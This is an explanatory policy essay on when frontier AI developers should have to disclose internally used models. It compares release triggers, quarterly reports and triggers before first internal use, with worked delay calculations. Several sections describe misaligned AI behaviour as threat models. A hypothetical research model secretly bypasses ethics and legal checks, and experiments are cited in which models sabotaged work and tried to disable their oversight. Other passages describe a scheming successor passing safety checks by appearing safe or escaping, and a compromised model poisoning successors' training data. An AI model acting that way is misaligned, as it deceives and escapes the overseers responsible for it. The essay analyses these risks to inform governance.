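# Capability-threshold triggers and the internal use of frontier AI before release

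## From training to release: the points at which a disclosure rule can fire

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually use a new one themselves for weeks or months before anyone else can. This stage is called internal use. Public release makes the model available to people outside the company through a chat product, a paid programming interface (API) or downloadable files.

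Some governments now require developers to disclose how they assess and limit the dangers of their models. Each such rule needs a trigger, the event or measurement that makes it apply. For ordinary products, regulators usually use the moment of sale, which works well when the danger falls on the customer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives the examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argues that powerful AI is different because harm can reach the public while the model is still inside the company. Thieves can steal the model, an employee can misuse it, or it can pursue goals that nobody intended.

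Under a release-based rule, outsiders also learn of a capability jump, an unusually large gain in ability from one model to the next, only after the developer has worked with the new model for weeks or months. The disclosure delay is the time from first internal use until someone outside the company learns what the model can do. It depends heavily on the point in the model's life at which the rule is triggered.

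### The stages and their possible triggers

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training is the stage of making a model that uses the most computing power. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers plan runs of this size in advance, so computing power offers the earliest trigger for a disclosure rule.

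The European Union's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU AI Office believes this duty can arise before training ends, since developers allocate their chips in advance. The Commission, which must keep a public list of such models, then knows that a large model is coming but not what it will be able to do. The size of the training run has also become a weaker guide to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refining models after pre-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

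That refinement, called post-training, alternates with tests until the model performs as its developer wants. A test result can also be a trigger if a rule or company policy has already set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, such as automating AI research, at which the rule or policy requires action. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain such thresholds. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, while a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

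At this stage only the staff who ran the test, and anyone they tell, know the score. The threshold has no effect until someone runs the right test, and the developer largely decides when that happens. Companies that sign the voluntary EU Code of Practice, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise light tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, but they choose and justify those points themselves. They may define the points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access or what tools the model can use. The full risk assessment can wait until shortly before the model goes on the market, unless something turns up earlier.

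First internal use is the point when staff or automated systems begin to rely on a new model for real work, beyond testing it. No public event marks this point, and testing can overlap with real work, as when an engineer gives the model a difficult bug to fix. A rule that fires here therefore needs a proxy that an inspector could check, such as the first day the model is allowed to change the company's own code, or the day more than a set number of employees have access.

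Definitions of internal deployment also differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term, much as above, for a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task instead. Its definition covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. The narrower definition gives a clear end date, but a duty based on it lapses at release, even though the model may go on doing research for its developer.

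METR recommends that, at a minimum, companies test a model for dangerous capabilities before its internal use becomes widespread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation. The first, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training or internal use of a new frontier model. Without a rule of this kind, outsiders learn that internal use has begun only if the company chooses to tell them or has given them inside access. Anthropic has given embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, access similar to an employee's.

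More teams then get access to the model, and the model gets more permissions, such as reading the company's code, writing to it, and perhaps launching training runs. Customers press a developer to keep versions stable, but that pressure is absent inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers can keep adjusting an internal system and connecting it to others without ever reaching a natural checkpoint. A fixed date can provide one, such as the deadline for a quarterly report to a regulator. A serious incident can also provide one, at this stage or any other, but only after something has gone wrong.

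At public release, the developer normally publishes a system card, a document reporting the model's tests and safeguards. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can then try the model themselves, so outsiders no longer depend on the developer's account. Kwon and Casper stress that internal use produces no such signals.

### Why the developer uses the model first

Companies delay release partly out of caution. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, welcomes the months companies spend testing and refining a model before release. Internal use is also easier to start because employees often work with versions that comply with any request, while customers get a model with content filters and training to refuse harmful requests.

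The stronger motives are commercial. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do part of their work may be worth more inside the company than on sale. Selling it would also give competitors the same tool. A developer therefore has reason to use its best model early and say little about it.

Most internal uses would matter little to outsiders, at least in their effect on the speed of AI progress. A model that drafts contracts or answers support tickets makes its owner more efficient but has little effect on when the next model arrives. AI research automation, the use of AI models to develop better AI models, can make the next model arrive sooner. It can also pass on flaws. Charnock and colleagues warn that a compromised or misaligned model used for research could poison the training data of its successors.

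By May 2026, Claude models had written over 80% of the code entering Anthropic's internal repositories, and engineers were adding roughly eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to Anthropic figures in a summary from Fudan University. The summary includes the caveat that more code need not mean proportionally more progress. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and attributes this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation.

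Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, simulated what would happen if, from January 2027, companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research. In the median result, the wait pushed back full automation of that research by about two months. The uncertainty is wide and the result comes from a simulation, but it suggests that early access for research brings full automation forward by nearly as long as the early access lasts.

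### The three parts of the delay

Take an invented frontier model, Model M. Its first internal use falls on 12 January 2027 and its public release on 20 April, 98 days later. The gap is modest by comparison with GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months. Suppose that Model M is far better at AI research than its predecessor. Before anyone outside can respond, someone has to notice the jump, someone has to report it, and whoever receives the report has to do something about it:

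total delay = (event to detection) + (detection to disclosure) + (disclosure to action)

The event here is the first internal use of a model with the new ability. If the developer's tests revealed the jump in ability before that day, the first part is zero. The first two parts make up the disclosure delay. A rule works in time if the sum of all the parts is shorter than the time in which harm or the next jump can occur.

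Suppose staff take 14 days to recognise what Model M can do, the company keeps the finding to itself for another 84 days until release, and a regulator then takes 30 days to act. The regulator therefore acts after 128 days, on 20 May. If the developer can build a similarly large improvement with Model M's help in 120 days, the regulator is eight days late. Had the company reported within a week of recognising the capability, the regulator would have acted within 51 days, by 4 March.

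An earlier trigger mainly shortens the middle part. It shortens the first part only if it also requires the developer to test. It does not shorten the last, so a regulator who needs five months to decide would be too late for Model M even with a report on the first day. Much also depends on who receives the report. Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and keep sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. Reporting to an outsider who cannot act, and may not tell someone who can, can end the disclosure delay without bringing action any closer.

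The limit on the other side of the comparison is harder to pin down, because nobody knows in advance when the next jump will come. It may come sooner the better Model M is at research, so there is likely to be the least time to respond to the jumps that most need a quick response.

### How old the news is in a periodic report

A rule can also require reports at regular intervals, regardless of events. If each report covers P days and the developer needs D days after the period closes to prepare it, a jump that the developer learns of x days before the close is x + D days old news when the report arrives. Since x ranges from 0 to P, the news is between D and P + D days old. If the developer is equally likely to learn of the jump on any day in the period, the average age is P/2 + D days.

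If the interval between reports (P) is 90 days and the preparation time (D) is 30 days, news of a capability jump is between 30 and 120 days old when it is reported, and 75 days old on average. Cutting a day from the preparation time lowers the average by a day, while cutting a day from the interval lowers it by only half a day. Any time the company took to notice the jump adds to these figures.

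Under such a schedule, the report on Model M could come after the model's public release. Suppose that the periods are calendar quarters, that the report takes 30 days to prepare, and that the company recognises the jump on 12 January, the first day of internal use. The quarter ends 78 days later, on 31 March, and the report is ready on 30 April, which is 108 days after first internal use and ten days after the public release. The report would precede the release only if the developer could prepare it in fewer than 20 days.

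The average also assumes that jumps fall at random within the period, but a developer chooses when to begin using a model. A developer that starts just after a new period opens has almost the whole of P before the period ends. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark results at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A major update would then be reported after D alone, without waiting for the period to end, so a developer that wants more time has a reason to call its updates minor.

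## The case for reporting at release or on a fixed schedule

Whether reports are due at release or on a fixed schedule, a developer can start using a new model before telling anyone outside. Supporters of reporting at release accept this because they think the public's strongest claim to information begins when the public can use the model. Supporters of a fixed schedule worry more about internal use, but think regular reports can cover it without a separate check on every new model.

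### Release as the trigger

A release-based rule is easy to enforce. Anyone can see when a release happens, so a regulator knows when a report is due without access to the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, "deploy" means making the model available to a third party.

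The release date can be unclear when a developer gives only some outsiders access to a model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 with no plans for a general release. California's definition would seem to cover such a preview, but a definition that required general availability would not.

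Release also lets more people misuse the model or be harmed by its mistakes. The staff analysis repeats a comparison by California's expert working group on frontier AI to the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. A duty to publish at release is meant to stop AI companies from doing the same. The comparison suits a release trigger because tobacco, unlike an unreleased model, did its harm through sales.

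Developers already produce most of the paperwork. Under SB 53 a system card can serve as the transparency report, so a company that publishes one has little new to write. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, telling the committee that it would formalise what many leading companies already did. The company added that without a legal duty, competition could tempt developers to disclose less as models grew more powerful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of rewriting Anthropic's safety policy, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues that governments find it much easier to require something companies already do than something nobody does yet.

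Trade secrets are another concern. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They objected, among other things, to the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send to the state. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called this frequency "unnecessary" and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries. That warning is more about how the state stores the summaries than when developers send them, and the bill already kept them confidential and restricted access to officials who need them.

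The commercial worry is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from details of how a company divides its computing power. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal use could also push competitors to speed up their own AI research. A report at release reveals less, since competitors are about to see the model anyway.

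A late trigger also lets researchers train a model, try it out and discard it without first asking whether that version needs a report. Most such versions never matter to anyone outside the company. The business groups made a related point about SB 53's whistleblower protections, saying that people who experiment with new things can disagree a good deal about what counts as a risk.

Federal legislators have also used release as the dividing line. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026 in the US House of Representatives, would require a transparency report before or at deployment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill would also stop states for three years from specifically regulating what a developer does before deployment (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The stated purpose is to let the federal government set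 up its own testing and oversight. Hess (2026) reports in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in July 2026 the White House was close to finalising a voluntary review of advanced models before public release, though it remained unclear which models would count as frontier.

Reviews tied to release need reviewers who can keep up with the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to match the pace of releases, which the companies set.

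Even people who back a release trigger have doubts about relying on it alone. The California committee's staff wrote that the quarterly summaries matter partly because the most serious risks may appear well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models. In 2025, Amodei was urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and risk plans before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He has since come to favour a trigger at the start of training or internal use.

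### Greenblatt's case for the calendar

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, an August 2025 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt grants that release is a convenient time for requirements, because companies already test models and publish system cards then, and adding to an existing process is easier than creating one. But he argues that companies are often rushing to release, and that the process is already complicated. If a release has to wait for a document, staff will finish the document on time even if its quality suffers, and safety researchers will waste effort on the rush.

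Anthropic's experience offers some evidence that even a fixed schedule can rush the work. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company once finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month limit because its teams were still improving their methods. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The pressure is greater when a report blocks a release, though, because each extra day of care delays revenue, while a late quarterly report holds up nothing else.

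Greenblatt also worries that a release deadline gives the impression that a model is safe until the company releases it. Greenblatt thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. Even people who agree may come to act as if the danger starts at release, because their procedures and deadlines are tied to it.

Finally, a release-based rule does not naturally cover a model that the company never releases. This matters most when internal models are highly capable in absolute terms and far ahead of public ones, say by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. Greenblatt gives the example of a company whose engineers now mostly manage teams of AI agents. A gap that large could come from greater secrecy or from the automation of AI research. Charnock and colleagues add that a system card naturally describes how internal models helped build the released model, but may leave out their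 other work, such as continuing AI research or evaluating other models.

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports. Reports due within a set period after each release, perhaps a month, would be second best but still better than a deadline before release. Companies would also have to report on an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than the public ones and had been used internally for longer than a set time. They could include this in the next quarterly report. To limit the burden, the duty could apply only above a certain level of capability. Companies could also delay disclosure, which would give them time to decide what to say and make them less likely to leak their release plans. Greenblatt thinks a delay of a few months is probably acceptable unless progress speeds up massively.

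This design raises hard measurement questions. Greenblatt considered a reporting duty that starts when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, whether or not it is released, but judged companies' thresholds too coarse for that to be enough. A phrase like "far more capable than public models" is also easy to interpret loosely. Greenblatt expected a trigger before internal use to worsen the rush and meet more resistance from companies, which would have to disclose unannounced models.

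Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report describes the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all public models and those internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. It must include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also promises to review any decisions it made between reports to use such models internally, and to say whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

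With a six-month interval and 30 days of preparation, news of a jump could be about seven months old when it reaches the public, and four months old on average. The policy shortens this delay if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, even if internal use began earlier.

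Karnofsky gives a reason to separate reports from decisions about release or development. Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would have to pause if a model crossed certain capability thresholds without very strong safeguards in place. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds. A scheduled report only has to describe the risk, so an unwelcome finding has milder consequences and is easier to report honestly. The drawback is that nobody is required to act on the finding.

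A schedule does not guarantee a good report either. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text prevents a perfunctory one, and hopes that comparison between companies will push them to be thorough. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Outsiders would need access to an unreleased model to check a quarterly report against it.

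Delaney and colleagues combine a quarterly report with a faster trigger. Their proposal builds on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If a new internal model is riskier than anything the developer has released, and the old safety case no longer holds for it, the developer should send the regulator an update within 14 days. The quarterly report is meant to catch the many small changes that add up to a large one. When little has changed, the developer can mostly reaffirm the previous report.

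If staff again need 14 days to recognise the jump in the invented Model M, the faster trigger's 14-day deadline from that point puts the update on 9 February, 70 days before release. Under the quarterly schedule, the update comes ten days after release. But the faster trigger depends on the company noticing that its own safety case has failed. Charnock and colleagues observe that a fixed schedule is simpler to enforce and easier to verify.

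### The safety margin that a schedule needs

Suppose a company reports in January that its best model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. In February it starts using a better model. Until the next report, the only evidence outsiders have about the new model comes from the old one. Greenblatt acknowledges that reporting on a schedule amounts to using results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one.

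Such evidence is sound only if progress is slow and gradual enough and the company's precautions are strong enough for models somewhat more capable than those already assessed. Greenblatt proposes that safeguards should suffice for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six.

The margin has to last until the next report is out. Measure it in months of progress at the usual speed and call it M. If progress becomes s times faster, the margin lasts only M/s months. With P months between reports and D months to prepare each one, the condition is:

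M/s ≥ P + D

As before, P + D is the maximum age of news in a periodic report. The table shows how much progress could speed up before a six-month margin ran out.

| Interval between reports | Preparation time | Margin must last | Largest speed-up a six-month margin can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | None: the margin is already too short |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 1.5 times |
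| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 3 times |
| 1 month | 1 week | About 1¼ months | Nearly 5 times |

More frequent reports help, but if a report takes a month to prepare, even continuous reporting fails once progress is more than six times faster. All of these limits are lower still if the regulator needs time to act after reading the report.

A sudden jump in progress can break the condition even if the long-term pace stays the same. If one new model brings three months' worth of ordinary progress at once, a six-month margin shrinks to three months on the day the company starts using the model, which is less than the four months a quarterly schedule needs. A developer can respond by strengthening its safeguards between reports, but outsiders will not know whether it has.

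Greenblatt concedes that if AI research automation or a new technical approach made progress much faster, a margin of this size would no longer be feasible and reports would have to come more often. Anthropic's current policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI capabilities advancing at twice the usual rate, so that one year brings two years of progress, with automated research a plausible cause of much of the change. At that rate a six-month margin would last three months, which is a month too short for a quarterly schedule with a month of preparation. Amodei has reported drastically faster progress since about the summer of 2026. He gives no figure that would settle whether the field has reached this rate, but his report makes a fixed schedule harder to defend than it was when Greenblatt wrote.

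The margin is also hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy included one, called a scaling buffer, for models scaled up sixfold. In its October 2024 revision, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied instead on rough predictions and past observations. Anthropic judged the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Yet the same revision doubled the time between tests, so any margin would have to last twice as long.

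How quickly a report becomes outdated depends on its argument. Delaney and colleagues regard the claim that a model lacks the ability to do harm as the one most likely to weaken, since the next model may have that ability. A claim that monitoring would catch harmful behaviour can still hold for a new model, provided someone keeps testing the monitoring against determined attempts to evade it. A fixed schedule is therefore safer when the company's case rests on recently tested controls than when it rests on what the last model could not do.

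### The incentive to keep a model internal

If a requirement applies only at release, a developer can avoid it by keeping the model inside the company. The developer may already want to do this to avoid sharing a good research tool with competitors. Delaney and colleagues expect this reluctance to release models to grow, and strict release requirements would add to it.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from the AI Futures Project, develops this into an argument against holding models back. It lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act among the measures that have delayed public release or could do so. Its central concern is that a company may use one model internally to build a stronger successor, and only later consider releasing the successor. If the first model has harmful goals, it may pass them on long before any check at release. A successor capable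 of seizing power might then pass the check by appearing safe, or escape before the check is complete.

A wide gap between internal and public models causes problems even if no model is misaligned. People outside the company have less warning of what is coming, and fewer researchers can study the newest systems. The company also gains power over everyone who has only older models. In *AI 2027*, the group's earlier fictional scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress, while public models lag months behind. This contributes to the lack of an effective response. The scenario illustrates how such a gap could do harm, but it isn't evidence that events would go that way.

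The post also gives reasons to hold a model back. Public release lets competitors use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Release also gives the model to people who might use it for biological or cyber attacks. According to the post, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is likely, though not certainly, harmful after that. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows down development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it even favors releasing them publicly before companies use them for that research.

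There is little evidence that reporting duties themselves cause delay. The delays the post describes happened because Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos and the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted GPT-5.6. A company that can meet a reporting duty with its usual system card has little reason to postpone a release. The incentive to delay becomes serious when release, unlike internal use, depends on passing long tests or exposes the company to heavy liability.

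A fixed schedule avoids most of the problem because a report is due whether or not the company releases the model. Greenblatt's additional duty for internal models that are well ahead of public ones even encourages release, since releasing the model ends the duty. That would help keep the gap between internal and public models small, but it would be unwelcome if the model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

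## The case for a trigger before first internal use

Release triggers and fixed schedules let a developer use a model internally first and report on it later. Several authors want to reverse that order. The developer would assess a new model, and in most versions tell someone outside the company, before or just as staff begin to rely on it. These authors think testing before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, though they don't oppose it, and METR calls it "likely a necessary measure".

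### Dangers that begin before release

The dangers that METR names (theft, misuse by insiders and misaligned behaviour) begin at different times. Employees can misuse a model once they have access to it, and the company can end that danger by withdrawing access. Theft becomes possible as soon as the company holds the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Switching the model off doesn't prevent theft, because a thief can still copy the weights. METR concludes that training a model is much harder to reverse than using or releasing it. A model could even misbehave during training.

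By first internal use, it is therefore already late to start preventing theft. METR wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, to avoid building models whose dangers they cannot contain, and to secure existing weights before building something more powerful. It compares AI development to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone uses the results.

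Testing before widespread internal use is only METR's minimum. A rule that applied only from that point would not cover a model available to just five executives, even though any one of them could misuse it.

METR also thinks the public should know about powerful models that it cannot use. Its example is a company's internal image generator that has no safeguards and can make a realistic photograph of any scene. If people know that such a tool exists, they can be more wary of suspicious images that might otherwise fool them.

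More recently, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges that customers' use is less likely than the company's own internal use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment that the company already knows of or that appears only in particular contexts. This is one company's view of its own models, but it supports METR's claim that release is the wrong point to check for this kind of danger.

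### Research that speeds up out of sight

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described how AI research automation could gather speed without anyone outside noticing. Their example uses algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same performance. They assume that it normally triples each year, so after t years it has grown by a factor of 3ᵗ. A company then hands part of its research to a new internal model, and efficiency begins to grow ninefold a year, or 9ᵗ. The time this company needs for a normal year's gain follows from:

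9ᵗ = 3, so t = ½

Efficiency now grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Because nine is three squared, research is moving at twice its old speed, and what used to be a year's progress takes six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but at three times the old speed, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year and the same gain would take four months.

If efficiency improved at twice the ordinary rate, the company would make 196 days' worth of ordinary progress during the 98 days that the invented Model M spends inside the company. The figure could be higher, because the company would use each better model to build the next, and progress would keep speeding up. But capability also depends on computing power, and better algorithms do not speed up the supply of chips.

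Until now, outsiders could follow AI progress partly by watching companies buy chips and build data centres, but this doesn't reveal progress that comes from software alone. Stix and colleagues also expect a company to replace its research model as soon as it has a better one, which would leave little time to check each model before it starts shaping its successor.

A hidden flaw could do great damage in these conditions. The authors are most concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their hypothetical example, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and freedom. It then finds that it gets more done by quietly working around ethics reviews and legal checks. Each success reinforces the habit, and by the time anyone notices, copies of the model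 may be running throughout the company. The authors also point to controlled experiments in which models deliberately introduced subtle mistakes and tried to disable their oversight.

The people who control the model could also misuse it. Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers with sole access to a system that outperforms human experts at persuasion, strategy and hacking. A traditional coup needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse or talk, but this group could rely on the model instead. Elected governments might not know the system existed until someone used it against them.

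How likely this is depends on how far software improvements alone can advance AI. If better models soon require far more chips for experiments, the company will have to acquire them, which may give outsiders advance warning. An early trigger is most valuable if outsiders get no such warning.

### What Apollo Research proposes

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies have an Internal Deployment Team test a new model for scheming and other dangerous capabilities before staff get access to it. In time, the team should also test whether the company's safeguards would hold if the model tried to defeat them. The company would decide beforehand which results call for which precautions. The team would then report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether the company may use the model at all, who may use it and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside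 experts to one of employees, and suggest that government officials could fill it once models become a matter of national security.

The company would also write a system card before internal use begins and give it to selected government agencies and the staff who will work with the model. The agencies would also see the test results, safeguards and access rules, and might be able to veto a decision in high-stakes cases. Companies and governments would draw up emergency plans together in case a danger got past these measures.

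The public would learn much less, perhaps only what kind of board and procedures exist, because the authors worry that details about internal models would intensify the race between companies.

All of this is voluntary, so a company that fears losing the race can ignore it. The authors hope governments can offer something in return, such as protection for data centres, faster security clearances or access to energy. That might persuade a company to share information, but it does not protect the board from a chief executive who wants to overrule it. The authors acknowledge that outside boards can fail in this way, and cite OpenAI's experience with its previous board.

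### What the developer would report

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for what a report should contain. They sort the information into four categories and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each.

| Category | Examples of what the developer would report | What outsiders gain | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of computing power used to run internal models | Early signs of a capability jump | Reveals research strategy; the tests are demanding to run |
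| Usage | Tasks; how long a model works without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | An idea of how far an error or sabotage could spread | Reveals ways of working; may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the safeguards; tests for misaligned behaviour | Evidence that the safeguards match the risk | Can show attackers, or the model itself, what to evade |
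| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to incidents | Evidence that someone is responsible for stopping misuse | May expose weak procedures |

Companies already publish some information about how they use their models internally. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview.

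Outside scrutiny can also lead directly to better safeguards. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. But Rein had access to the systems themselves, which a written report does not provide.

A duty to disclose can also have unwanted effects. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may examine itself less closely if it has to publish what it finds, and that another may read that its competitors have weaker rules and decide its own are good enough. They do not estimate how much staff time the reports would take, but expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list all its internal models.

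For companies that cannot report everything, the paper prioritises four questions. How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards are in place? Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? Only the answer to the first question would directly reveal a jump in capabilities. The answer to the last might give an indirect warning, since a fall in the share of changes reviewed by experts could mean that the company is handing more of its research to AI.

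### The test proposed by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Besides a list of contents, a reporting rule needs criteria for which models require a report. Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, limit their 14-day updates to internal systems riskier than anything the developer has released. A system can be riskier because it is more capable, because it has fewer safeguards, or because its training makes misalignment harder to rule out. So an old model counts if the company has removed its safeguards, as does a model that reasons in numerical form instead of readable words. Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not count.

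The paper treats misbehaviour by the model and misuse by an insider as separate threats when judging whether the old safety case still holds. For each, it considers means (whether the model or person could cause the harm), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the controls would let them). If any of these has increased since the last report, the safety case needs an update, which can be short if only part of the argument has changed. A developer that has no safety case yet must write one.

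The report should include the best arguments against its own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. The report could show how far the company has automated its research by giving the share of real programming tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete. It could also compare the computing power used for experiments designed by AI with that used for experiments designed by people.

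A safety case has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public, not that the risk is zero. This keeps the report focused on what is new, but it also ties the standard to whatever companies have released, so a more dangerous internal model will pass if public models become more dangerous.

First internal use triggers the standard, which requires no report beforehand. Suppose staff begin using Model M on 12 January, after tests have shown how good it is at AI research. Under the Apollo proposal, an agency would have the system card by that day. Under the Institute's standard, with the 14 days counted from first internal use, a regulator would have the update by 26 January. If the regulator again takes 30 days to act, it would act by 11 February under the proposal or 25 February under the standard. Both dates are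 well before 12 May, when the developer could have a similarly large improvement ready with Model M's help.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against a stricter scheme, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors' verdicts would therefore rest on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to continue, and might give companies approval for dangerous development. This is a reason to distrust the conclusion of a safety case, but less of a reason to reject the trigger, because a regulator would learn from even a poorly argued report that a more capable model is in use.

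### Amodei's two starting points

In the November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. The essay's first principle for legislation would also require them at the start of training and at the start of internal use. As Lifland quotes the principle, each assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security.

Assessments at the start of training and before first internal use call for different kinds of evidence. When training begins there is no finished model to test, so the company can only forecast what the model will do and show that it can keep the weights safe. By first internal use, the company can test the model itself. The earlier assessment is therefore suited to METR's concern about theft, and the later one to its concerns about misuse and misalignment.

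The wording that Lifland quotes, however, requires companies to complete the assessments but to make public only serious incidents, so a company could assess Model M on time and leave everyone else unaware of it until April. Amodei's other principles would help close this gap. Government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models, and embedded evaluators would check whether safeguards work as the company describes. The government could also block internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

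Lifland supports all of these but expects disputes over which risks are unacceptable, because the science of risk assessment is immature. Even so, Lifland prefers government judgement to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Amodei goes beyond reporting and also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve its successors.

### When internal use begins

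Each of these proposals needs a date on which the duty begins, and Kwon and Casper doubt that there is one. A model may move gradually from experiments to everyday work. A tested model can also split into several versions that develop separately. The California and New York laws both refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger. A functional trigger applies when the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. These conditions match the risk well, but a regulator cannot easily check them. A mechanical trigger applies when a measured quantity, such as the total computing power spent running the model, passes a set limit. This is easier to check but may not match the risk.

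A mechanical trigger can take effect too early or too late. Suppose the duty begins after 50,000 hours of use on specialised chips. A team that spends 1,000 chip-hours a day on safety tests would reach the limit in 50 days, even if nobody relied on the model. A small group that spends 200 chip-hours a day using the model to redesign the company's training methods would take 250 days to reach it.

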